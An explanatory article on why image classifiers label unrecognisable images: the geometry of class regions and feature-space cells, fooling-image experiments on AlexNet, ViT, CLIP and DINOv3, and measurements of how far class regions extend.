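# Why image classifiers assign unusual images to classes: the geometry of class regions and features

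## How does an image classifier divide all possible images into classes?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in these steps, called weights. The classifier returns a label for any image of the right size, including hospital scans, wallpaper patterns and television static. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) gives the example of a network for everyday objects that labels a radiology image of a liver "Airplane" with 100% confidence.

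Researchers often describe such results geometrically. They treat each image as a point in a space with a great many dimensions, and the classifier as a way of dividing that space into regions, one for each class. The classifier labels the liver scan an airplane because the scan's point lies in the airplane region. Researchers then have to explain how that region came to extend to a part of the space that contains no images of airplanes.

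### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each described by three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Each small picture in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford course lecture). Listed in a row, these numbers are the coordinates of a single point. The input space is the set of all such points, one for every possible image of that size. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in larger systems, the input space has 150,528 dimensions.

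There are 256 to the power of 3,072 different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of them look like coloured static. The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 images.

Distance in input space is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Li and colleagues show a portrait and three altered copies, all at the same distance from the original. One copy has parts covered, one is shifted by a single pixel and one is tinted.

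The simplest classifier works on the pixels directly. For each class, it multiplies every pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then assigns the image to the class with the highest total. The lecture does this for an image of four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the classes cat, dog and ship. The dog total is 437.9, far above the other two, so the classifier labels the image a dog. Four pixels can hardly depict anything, but the classifier has to choose one of the three classes. Such a classifier can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so it fails when, for instance, one class forms a ring and another fills the space both inside and outside it.

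Deep networks get around this by transforming the image first. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer before the class scores produces a fairly short list of numbers, the image's features. Nobody decides in advance what each feature should measure. Yousefzadeh's main example is a twenty-layer network that turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 64 features. A larger model in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) has 768 features for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Each possible list of features is a point in feature space, so every image has exactly one point there.

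The remaining steps are short. A final linear layer, the readout, computes

z = Wh + b

where h is the list of features, W a table of weights with one row per class, b a list with one bias per class, and z the list of resulting scores, the logits. Written out for a single class k, this is z_k = w_k · h + b_k: multiply each feature by the matching weight in row k, add up the products, add the bias. It is the same sum as in the four-pixel example, with features in place of pixels.

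A function named softmax then turns the logits into numbers that behave like probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

for K classes. Exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the K results sum to 1. Logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, for example, become 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence, and the class it belongs to is the label. Since a larger logit always has a larger exponential, softmax never changes which class comes first. Yousefzadeh drops it from the equations when he computes where one class ends and the next begins.

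### Convex cells in feature space

Class k beats class j wherever w_k · h + b_k is greater than w_j · h + b_j. Moving everything to one side gives

(w_k − w_j) · h + (b_k − b_j) > 0.

With two features, the points where the left side equals zero form a straight line. With three they form a plane, and with 64 a flat surface of 63 dimensions. Class k scores higher than the other class on one side of this surface, which is called a half-space. The classifier chooses class k only where it scores higher than every other class, which is the part of feature space where all of its half-spaces overlap. Each class has nine half-spaces in CIFAR-10 and 999 in ImageNet, one for each other class. We call this overlap the cell of class k.

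Every cell is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Tětková and colleagues give a short proof from a textbook by Bishop and Nasrabadi. Any point on the line between two feature points in the cell of class k is a mixture of the two, say 70% of one and 30% of the other. Because the readout is linear, each logit at that point is the same 70:30 mixture of its values at the two ends. Class k has the highest logit at both ends, so it also has the highest logit at the point between them.

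The proof holds for any readout weights, including random ones, so convex cells in the last layer are not evidence that a network has learned a well-defined concept. The proof also doesn't guarantee that every class has a cell. If the biases are zero and the weights of one class are an average of the weights of other classes, its logit is always the same average of their logits and can never be strictly the highest.

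The decision boundary consists of the points where two classes tie for the highest logit. A tie for second place does not count, because one class still has the highest logit.

When all biases are zero, doubling every feature doubles every logit and does not change their order. Each cell is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin, the point where all features are zero. The appendix of *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition* (2023) illustrates this with four classes and two features, where the cells are wedges that meet at the origin. Biases shift the wedges, but the cells still look like wedges where the features are much larger than the biases. With biases, a cell can also be closed off on all sides, but not every cell can be, because a finite number of bounded cells cannot fill an unbounded space.

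### Class regions in input space

The class region of "cat" in input space is the set of all images whose features fall in the cat cell. This region can have a more complicated shape than the cell, because the layers before the readout can fold and bend the space.

For example, a toy network might classify images of two grey pixels with brightness x and y. Its only feature is their absolute difference, h = |x − y|, and its readout labels an image "edge" when h exceeds 100 and "plain" otherwise. In feature space, each class occupies one unbroken stretch of a line. In input space, the edge region has two separate pieces with the plain region between them. The images (200, 20) and (20, 200) are both labelled "edge", but the image halfway between them, (110, 110), is labelled "plain".

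Real networks do this on a far larger scale. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Two such units are enough to compute |x − y|. A network of ReLU units divides input space into a large number of flat-sided pieces, and within each piece its logits are linear functions of the pixels. The argument about half-spaces therefore applies within each piece, where each class occupies either one convex part or nothing. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes a class's full region as a union of these parts. Such a union can have dents and holes or consist of disconnected regions, and we can find out which of these a given trained network has only by measuring it.

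A network stores no map of its class regions. In *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*, Aldroubi (2026) points out that a softmax classifier defines these regions only implicitly, through inequalities among logits, which makes them hard to extract or draw. It is easy to find which region an image lies in by running the network on it, but doing this for every possible image is infeasible.

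We know without any measurement that the class regions leave no gaps. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) state formally that if a classifier has an answer for every point, the sets of points with the same answer cover the whole space and never overlap. Exact ties are the only awkward case, and software settles them by a fixed rule, such as choosing the class that comes earlier in the list. The list of classes is fixed before the network runs, and a standard list has no entry for "none of these". The softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the listed classes, so none is left for anything else, and with ten classes the highest is always at least 0.1. The network must also choose a listed class for fooling images, the name that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* to images that people cannot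 recognise but that a network labels with near certainty.

*Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (2016) defines a class's region both as the points where the class has the highest probability and as the points where its probability exceeds a threshold. The first definition gives the class region described so far. The second gives a narrower, high-confidence region, and high-confidence regions can leave gaps. With a threshold of 0.9, an image that gets 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog lies in the class region of cat but in no high-confidence region. An engineer can build a classifier that declines to answer for images in these gaps, but this rule is added after the softmax and helps only if unusual images get low confidence.

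### Training fixes labels at a few points only

Training begins with random weights. A program runs the network on labelled images, computes a number called the loss, which is large when the answers are bad, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss for the whole collection is the average:

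L = −(1/N) × (log p(correct class of image 1) + … + log p(correct class of image N)).

Each term in the training loss comes from one of the N training images. Engineers often add terms for shifted or mirrored copies of these images, or a penalty on large weights, which doesn't depend on any image. Even with these additions, the loss for a network trained on everyday objects has no term that depends on how it classifies a liver scan.

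The classifier still labels the liver scan because it applies the weights it learned from the training images to every other image too. If a training step moves a flat boundary in feature space to put a misclassified frog image on the correct side, the whole boundary moves, including parts far from any training image. Nguyen and colleagues made the related point that a class may cover much more of input space than its training examples occupy. People choose the architecture, the training images and the loss, and they check the result on held-out images (10,000 in CIFAR-10). The liver scan's label results from those choices and partly from chance, without anyone choosing it directly.

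Repeated training runs give an idea of how much chance affects a classifier. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) lists three main sources of this variation: the random starting weights, the random grouping of images into batches, and the sampling of the data. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, found that networks with the same structure, settings and training data give different predictions on individual new examples, even in very simple artificial problems. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement between runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The runs disagreed more on images the network got wrong, but they also disagreed on some it got right. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020) reports that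 networks differing only in their starting weights all reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, yet their deeper layers arranged the same test images differently.

*Let's Agree to Agree* (2019), by contrast, reports that networks of one architecture classified ImageNet, CIFAR and text collections similarly throughout training, even when each network had its own training set from the same source. The two findings are compatible, since networks can agree on most images and still differ on a noticeable minority. But these comparisons use test examples of the same kind as the training data, so the training loss included many terms for similar examples. It included none for images like static or a liver scan, so there is less reason to expect two training runs to agree on them.

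### An example with three classes

A readout with two features and three classes is small enough to work out by hand. Let the biases be zero and the weights be (1, 0) for class 1, (−0.5, 0.87) for class 2 and (−0.5, −0.87) for class 3. Drawn as arrows from the origin, the three rows of weights point in directions 120 degrees apart. The cells are three equal wedges, and that of class 1 opens to the right, 60 degrees to either side of the horizontal axis. The features may be negative here. (In a network whose features come straight out of ReLU units they could not be, and class 3 would never win.)

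Three feature points on the horizontal axis give the following results.

| Features | Logits | Label | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | class 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | class 1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| (10, 0) | 10, −5, −5 | class 1 | 0.9999994 | 8.7 |

All three points belong to the same cell, so the classifier gives them the same label, but its confidence differs greatly between them. On this axis, the logit of class 1 exceeds each of the others by 1.5r, where r is the value of the first feature, and the softmax formula reduces to 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−1.5r)). The confidence is one third at the origin, where all classes tie, passes 0.9 at about r = 1.93, and keeps rising towards 1 as r increases.

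Now suppose that every training image of class 1 has features within 0.5 of the point (2, 0). The point (10, 0) is at least 7.5 away from all of them, yet it gets the highest confidence of the three points. The point (0.2, 0) is much nearer to them, at a distance between 1.3 and 2.3, but gets the lowest. The softmax formula uses the features, weights and biases but not the distance to the training images, so confidence here reflects how far a point is from the boundaries, regardless of whether any training images are nearby.

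A network can also have low confidence about an image it was trained on. If the training set included an unusual example of class 1 with features (1, 1.6), that point would lie just inside the wedge, 0.06 from the boundary with class 2, and the network's confidence would be only 0.51.

The example leaves out the layers that produce the features. Those layers determine whether any image would have the features (10, 0). Yousefzadeh notes that the step from pixels to features is not one-to-one, so an image can have the features (2, 0), in the middle of the training images' features, without looking like any of those images.

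## What happens when an image belongs to none of the classes?

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues used a program to generate images that a classifier would label with high confidence. They hoped that people would recognise the objects too, and wrote that they had not set out to fool a network. But the program produced static and abstract patterns, and the classifier labelled many of them as a particular animal or object with more than 99% confidence. Those networks are long out of date, but other researchers have since fooled newer ones in much the same way.

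### Evolving images for a classifier

The experiments used two networks. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, misclassified 42.6% of test images when choosing among 1,000 classes, which was near the best results of the time. LeNet, a smaller network, classified 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with an error rate of 0.94%.

An evolutionary algorithm generated the images. For each class, it stored the image with the highest confidence so far for that class. At each step, it picked a stored image, changed it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaced the stored one. The algorithm selected images only by confidence, not by whether they resembled photographs.

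The team encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts as random noise and changes independently of the others, so the results look like static. In the other encoding, a small pattern-generating network computes each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves and bell curves. These functions produce symmetry and repetition, and a single change can alter the whole picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures, choosing by eye which ones to breed from. Many of the results show recognisable objects, and AlexNet's label was often close to the name people had given. The encoding could therefore have produced recognisable images in the experiment too.

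In fewer than 50 rounds of change and selection, every run produced, for each of the ten digits, static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The patterned images reached that confidence after only a few rounds. Those labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

The team suspected that MNIST was too small a training set, so they repeated the experiment on AlexNet. Static worked less well there. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, far above the 0.1% that an even split would give, and 45 classes reached 99% or more. The patterned images did much better, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. AlexNet's median confidence for photographs was 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong, so confidence alone would not distinguish a typical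 patterned image from a correctly classified photograph.

The third method, gradient ascent, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the probability of the chosen class. It then changes all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, it reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding a penalty for pixel values far from the average made the images easier to recognise and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

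Many of the patterned images contain some features of their class. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The algorithm only had to find features that set a class apart from the other 999, so it could leave out the rest of the object.

Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to match. ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested two ways this might explain the difficulty. AlexNet was trained on more pictures of these animals, so it may have learned to recognize them better. Or the softmax might be responsible, because if an image has equally high logits for two breeds of spaniel, neither breed can get more than half of the probability. The experiments did not show which explanation was correct.

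### Other networks and a class for fooling images

If fooling images depended on quirks of one training run alone, a second network would give them the same label only by chance. The team trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved patterned images on each and tested them on the other. On average, both copies gave 64.4% of the images the same label. For two copies of LeNet the figure was 46.0%, which is weaker evidence because chance agreement is more likely with only ten labels. But both copies of AlexNet gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images.

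Networks of different design agreed less. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, on the labels of 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Both rates are still far above chance with 1,000 classes. All these networks learned from the same photographs, such as those of orange starfish in blue water, and the photographs seem to determine much of how the networks label images with similar colours. The remaining disagreement must come from the networks' designs or from chance.

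Averaging the confidence of several networks did not solve the problem either. When the algorithm searched for images that raised the mean confidence of three networks with different designs, it still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median was 65.2%.

The obvious remedy is to give the network a class for such images. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to the ImageNet training set as class number 1,001, trained a new network from scratch, and then evolved new patterned images to fool it. The network's median confidence in these images was 11.7%, down from 88.1% for the original network, and its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. But the improvement depended on giving the new class about seven times as many images as any other, and the same remedy failed on MNIST. The team repeated the cycle of fooling and retraining there until they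 had 15 networks. Median confidence fell at times, including to 72.5% for the fourth network, but was back up to 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though fooling images by then made up about a quarter of the training set.

A further test suggests why ImageNet was different. The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class. It had partly learned to detect the style of the pattern generator, which is easier to distinguish from photographs than from pen strokes. Detecting that style helps against one kind of fooling image, but it does not give a network a general way to tell that an image contains none of its classes.

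### The hypothesis of oversized regions

Nguyen and colleagues proposed that these results occur because the networks are discriminative models, which learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Such a model learns the boundaries between classes, but not how likely an image is to occur. Its class regions can therefore extend far beyond the training examples, and a fooling image may get high confidence because it lies deep inside one of them, like the point (10, 0) in the three-class example above.

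A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, y) of image and label, which also gives p(x), the probability of the image itself. Suppose that a model has only two classes, cat and dog, which are equally common. For an ordinary cat photograph, let the probability density of the image be 10⁻³ among cats and 10⁻⁶ among dogs. For a patch of static, let the two densities be 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁵³. The probability of "cat" given the image is the cat density divided by the sum of both densities:

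p(cat | x) = p(x | cat) / (p(x | cat) + p(x | dog)) = 1 / (1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999.

The result is the same for both images because it depends only on the ratio of the densities. But p(x) is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the photograph and 5 × 10⁻⁵¹ for the static. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier with access to p(x) could lower its confidence when p(x) was very low. They could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet-sized images. A generative classifier would still need to use p(x) itself, because if it reported only p(y | x), it would be as confident about the static as about the photograph.

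The experiments tested only part of the hypothesis. They showed that networks can classify unrecognisable images with very high confidence, that search can find such images for most classes, and that some of the images fool several networks. The experiments did not measure how far the images lay from a decision boundary or from the training images, or how much of input space each class occupied. A successful search finds a single point, which could lie in a large region or a thin one. The illustration of a large region with a small cluster of examples in one corner is therefore a sketch of the idea rather than a measured result.

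The size of the regions is also limited. Two classes cannot both have more than half of the probability for the same image, so the shares of input space in which the 1,000 classes have over 50% confidence add up to at most 1. At least half of the classes must then have a share of 0.2% or less. The hypothesis can still hold, because even a tiny share of such a space can be far larger than the part that real photographs occupy, but "large" has to mean large compared with the examples.

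The starfish colours suggest another explanation, that the network responds to real features of a class even when the rest of the object is missing. Both explanations may be right, and the patterned images don't distinguish between them because they contain such features. The static is better evidence for oversized regions, since people see little or nothing of the class in it, though it also worked least well on AlexNet.

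### Later tests on classifiers

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two newer ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a much deeper network of the same general family as AlexNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into squares (here 16 × 16 pixels) and combines information from all of them at every layer. The paper also introduces a simpler method, called SPOOF, which starts with a black image. It repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random number, and keeps the change only if the confidence for the chosen class rises.

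The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes. A try is one image shown to the network.

| Method and tries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Patterns, 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns, 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Dots on black (SPOOF), 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

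With the original settings, AlexNet's results are close to those of 2014. With about six times as many tries, the search finds static that AlexNet labels with near certainty for most classes. The low median of 21.59% was therefore the result of stopping the search early. This removes one objection to the hypothesis of oversized regions, but it still doesn't measure the regions.

The vision transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with static and dots, but AlexNet was easier to fool with patterns. SPOOF changed only 1% to 4% of the black image, so the results look like a dark screen with scattered coloured specks. It made no progress on a minority of AlexNet's classes, which the medians do not reflect. These failures lowered AlexNet's mean confidence under SPOOF to 75.4%, compared with 99.4% for ViT-B/16. All three designs date from 2020 or earlier, so the table does not describe the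 best classifiers of 2026.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the retraining experiment, with 10,000 fooling images in a new class. SPOOF got median confidences of 97% or more against all three retrained networks, though with three times as many tries. Only static on ResNet-50 became much harder, with a fall from 79.5% to 2.6%. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues had trained every layer of a new network, whereas Gupta and colleagues changed only the readout. A new row in the readout cuts an extra cell out of feature space but does not change any image's features. The test shows that adding a cell is not enough, but the team did not test a network whose features had also developed with fooling images in the training set.

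One can also start from a real photograph and remove what makes it recognisable while keeping its label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) does this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At the largest changes, the networks still gave all the altered images their old labels. CLIP, an unrelated model used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 24% of the CIFAR-10 images and 33% of the ImageNet ones, where guessing would give 10%. Random noise of the same strength did less damage than the deliberate changes on ImageNet, leaving 61% of images recognisable to CLIP, but more damage on CIFAR-10. If CLIP is a fair substitute for people, images from both datasets can become largely unrecognisable without leaving their class regions.

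### Image–text models

CLIP itself has no fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a list of numbers g(x), and another turns a caption into a list f(c) of the same length. The score of the pair is their cosine similarity:

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (|g(x)| |f(c)|).

CLIP's score for an image and a caption is 1 when their two lists of numbers, drawn as arrows, point the same way, and 0 when the arrows are at right angles. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and picks the caption with the highest score. The length of the image's list, g(x), affects all scores equally, so it doesn't change which caption is picked. The classifier is therefore equivalent to a readout whose rows are the captions' lists, scaled to length 1, with all biases zero. Its cells are again cones, and every image still gets one of the captions.

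Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that match many captions. Real paintings such as the Mona Lisa scored about 0.3 with their own titles, while an unrecognisable image made by a gradient method scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles in the test. Another image, optimised for 25 ImageNet classes together, scored higher than 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. This failure differs from AlexNet's because the ten captions' scores for the image almost tie, so none is a clear winner. The harm comes when images are ranked for a caption, as in an image search, because the same meaningless image would come first for every title.

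Freiberger and colleagues traced much of the problem to a known flaw in CLIP, which places images and captions in separate parts of the space. This gap keeps real photographs from scoring much above 0.3, even with a perfect caption, and leaves room for unnatural images to score higher. When the team moved the images and captions closer together, the 25-class image outscored only 3.2% of the photographs. But a new image, optimised against the corrected model, still outscored 63.2%, so the gap does not explain all of the weakness. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of a similar kind, were also vulnerable.

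In the most recent test, *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied the dot method to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, with one target class at a time. Each image started as a plain white square of 224 × 224 pixels. After 50,000 tries for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the intended caption ranked first for 94.1% of the images. On average, the images differed from plain white in 0.29% of their colour values, or about 440 of 150,528. Their scores with the intended captions averaged 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes.

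The same method worked on DINOv3, which learns from images without captions. The target for each class was the average of the features of 50 photographs, and 85.8% of the dotted images were closer to their own target than to any of the other 999 targets. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on the gap between images and captions. The rate was 96.5% for a smaller version of DINOv3 and 72.5% for a larger one, but three sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend.

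The dots' positions and colours matter. When the same number of dots had random positions and colours, the intended class came first only 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The method also failed when it started from random noise instead of a blank image. The successful images were fragile too. In a check on 64 of the OpenCLIP images, mild JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%, and trimming the edges cut it to 4.7%.

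The dotted images rarely worked on models other than the one they were made for. Of those made for one version of OpenCLIP, another version, which divides images into larger squares, ranked the intended class first for only 1.1%, and DINOv3 did so for 0.6%. The patterned images of 2014 carried over between AlexNet and GoogLeNet about 20% of the time. The comparison is rough because the networks and methods differ, but it is consistent with the idea that the patterns contain features many networks learn, while the dots exploit details of a single network.

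Gupta and colleagues also blended dotted images gradually into real photographs of the same class. The similarity to the class often dropped sharply along the way and recovered only near the photograph. A straight path between two images that match a class well can therefore pass through images that match it poorly, as expected if the class region has dents or separate pieces. The test does not show that the two images lie in separate pieces, because a curved path might avoid the drop.

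### Images that nobody optimised

All these images come from a search for high confidence. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested whether something similar happens with ordinary photographs. They built two collections by selecting unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

ImageNet-O contains 2,000 photographs of things outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, so no label on the list is correct. A Tyrannosaurus is one example, because the only dinosaur on the list is Triceratops. The researchers who built the dataset took candidates from a larger version of ImageNet and kept clear pictures to which ResNet-50 gave a standard label with high confidence. They then tested whether other networks' confidence could separate these pictures from photographs that did belong to a class. For DenseNet-121, another common network of the time, confidence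 did little better than chance. The test is meaningful only for networks trained solely on the 1,000 standard classes. A network trained on the larger collection has already seen the extra objects, which the researchers warn makes the task trivial.

Each of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A does belong to a standard class, but the network usually puts it in another. DenseNet-121 labelled about 2% of them correctly, while ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on usual photographs of the same classes. The graduate students who assembled the collection labelled about 90% of its photographs correctly. For pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between unrelated classes such as cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. These results are for networks from 2019, and Hendrycks and colleagues already found that newer designs did better.

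The low scores are poor evidence of how often such errors occur, because the team collected only failures. Their figures for one class are more useful. They downloaded 81,413 photographs that users of a nature website had labelled as dragonflies. They then removed every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly from any of ten crops, or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925, or 11%. Some of these may have had wrong labels or shown hardly any dragonfly, so 11% probably overestimates the rate of real errors. Even so, the team could collect thousands of such failures from unaltered photographs.

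*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used plain random noise, which needs no selection, to test chatbots that answer questions about images. It took multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as the colour of the sky, and replaced each photograph with noise. Unlike a standard classifier, the chatbots could choose "None of the above", which was then the only defensible answer. The 20 open-source models chose it 54% of the time on average, and 66% when the instructions told them to rely strictly on the image. The models differed widely, with Qwen2.5-VL choosing it for 91% of the questions and VILA1.5 for 13%.

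These errors may have nothing to do with the geometry of image features. A chatbot can answer "grey" whatever the image contains, because skies are often grey. The team tested the large commercial models only on real photographs. On these, Gemini-2.5-Pro was best at recognising when none of the options fitted, choosing "None of the above" for 52% of the questions where that was the correct answer. Adding a "none of these" option lets a model decline the other options, but the model still has to learn when to choose it.

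## How large are class regions, and what shape do they have?

The searches for fooling images did not settle whether class regions are larger than the part of image space the training data covers, so researchers have to measure the regions. They use searches for this too, because almost every random sample is static. They have measured how many directions a region extends in, whether it is connected, how far it reaches from a photograph, and how close its boundary is to the photograph.

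### Dimension from random slices

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measured the dimension of high-confidence regions. These are the parts of class regions where confidence exceeds a threshold, usually 50% in this paper.

Their method relies on the fact that two randomly placed flat spaces that extend without end almost always meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the space around them, and almost always miss each other otherwise. In three dimensions, for example, a random line almost always meets a random plane (1 + 2 = 3), but two random lines almost always miss each other (1 + 1 = 2). We can therefore find the dimension of a hidden flat space by taking random slices of increasing dimension d until they reliably hit it. If the smallest such d is d*, the hidden space has dimension D − d*.

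For CIFAR-10 images, D is 3,072. Each trial starts at X₀, a training image from some class other than the target, and picks d random directions v₁ to v_d at right angles to one another. The slice consists of all points of the form

X = X₀ + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θ_d v_d.

A gradient method adjusts the numbers θ to maximize the probability of the target class. With d = 10, it can only add ten fixed patterns of static in varying amounts, so it cannot change pixels one at a time. The team ran ten trials for each value of d, fitted a curve to the highest probabilities reached, and took d* as the value of d where the curve crosses 50%.

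For a 20-layer network with over 90% accuracy, d* was below 72 for all ten classes, so every region had a dimension above 3,000. A second network trained from new random weights gave similar values. The photographs of a single class vary in far fewer directions. About 98 directions account for 90% of their variation, and another estimate, based on how evenly the variation is spread, gives 260. The measure closest to the one used for the regions gives 4.5. By this standard, the regions extend far beyond their data, as Nguyen and colleagues suspected.

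### What the dimension means

The set of points where a class has more than 50% probability always has the full 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary sense, because a small enough change to any pixel keeps the probability above 50%. This region is also not a flat space. Fort and colleagues therefore define the figure D − d* differently, through a quantity called Gaussian width.

To find the Gaussian width of a set T, draw a vector g of D independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, find the point of T that lies farthest in the direction of g, and average over many draws:

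w(T) = average over g of max (g · x), for x in T.

Before applying this, they project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around X₀, which keeps the region's directions from X₀ and discards its distances. The effective dimension is then w². For an n-dimensional flat space through X₀, w² is about n, so this agrees with the ordinary definition of dimension.

A theorem by the mathematician Yehoram Gordon connects the width to the slices. If w is less than √(D − d), then

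probability of a miss ≥ 1 − 3.5 × exp(−(√(D − d) − w)² / 18).

For slices of 72 dimensions, √(D − d) is √3,000, or about 54.8. At least 99.998% of these slices would miss a region with w = 40 (an effective dimension of 1,600). If slices of that size regularly hit the class region, it must be wider. But the theorem alone does not give the figure of 3,000. If 72-dimensional slices hit a region half of the time, the inequality only requires w to be at least 48.9, an effective dimension of about 2,390. Fort and colleagues get the higher figure by treating the region like a flat space, for which the change from missing to hitting is sharp.

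Effective dimension describes how large a region looks from X₀. A ball of radius r centred at distance R has an effective dimension of about D(r/R)². If the radius is half the distance, the effective dimension is about 768 out of 3,072. To reach 3,000, the radius must be 98.8% of the distance, so that X₀ almost touches the ball. A half-space has nearly the full dimension from any distance, because almost every line intersects it.

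The search can miss a confident point in the slice, which would make the dimension look too low. The dimension could also look too high, because the published procedure has no step that keeps colour values between 0 and 255. Some of the measured extent may therefore lie outside the set of possible images.

### How training changes the dimension

Fort and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training set perfectly but does no better than guessing on new images. Its regions had clearly lower dimensions than those of a network of the same design trained on the same photographs with the correct labels. The dimension therefore depends on whether the labels follow some pattern in the images.

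The dimension also depends on the number of training images. The team trained networks on subsets of 250 to 50,000 images, each time until the network classified its whole training set correctly. The dimension rose with the number of images, from far below 3,072 for the smallest subsets to nearly 3,072 for the largest, and adding altered copies of the images raised it further. One might instead expect a network trained on few examples to have large regions, which more examples would trim. Fort and colleagues suggest that additional examples may join previously separate parts of a region, but they did not test this.

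Wider networks, with more units per layer, had regions of higher dimension, as did networks that coped better with noise and other image damage. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, had regions of lower dimension. For the average to be high, most of the networks have to be confident about the same image, so the ensemble's region is roughly the overlap of theirs. When random flat spaces overlap, their numbers of missing dimensions add up. For example, two planes in a room, each missing one dimension, meet in a line, which is missing two. As expected, d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks in small ensembles. The lower dimension also fits the 2014 result that fooling images were harder to find for the average of three networks than for one. Averaging usually improves accuracy even though it lowers the dimension, so a high dimension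 is not necessary for high accuracy.

### Dimension is not volume

A region can extend in nearly every direction and still have very little volume. In a cube with sides of length 1, a slab that is 0.001 thick and runs the full length in every other direction fills 0.1% of the volume, whether the cube has three dimensions or 3,072. If a region in the 3,072-dimensional cube is 0.001 thick in 72 directions and runs the full length in the other 3,000, it fills 10⁻²¹⁶ of the volume.

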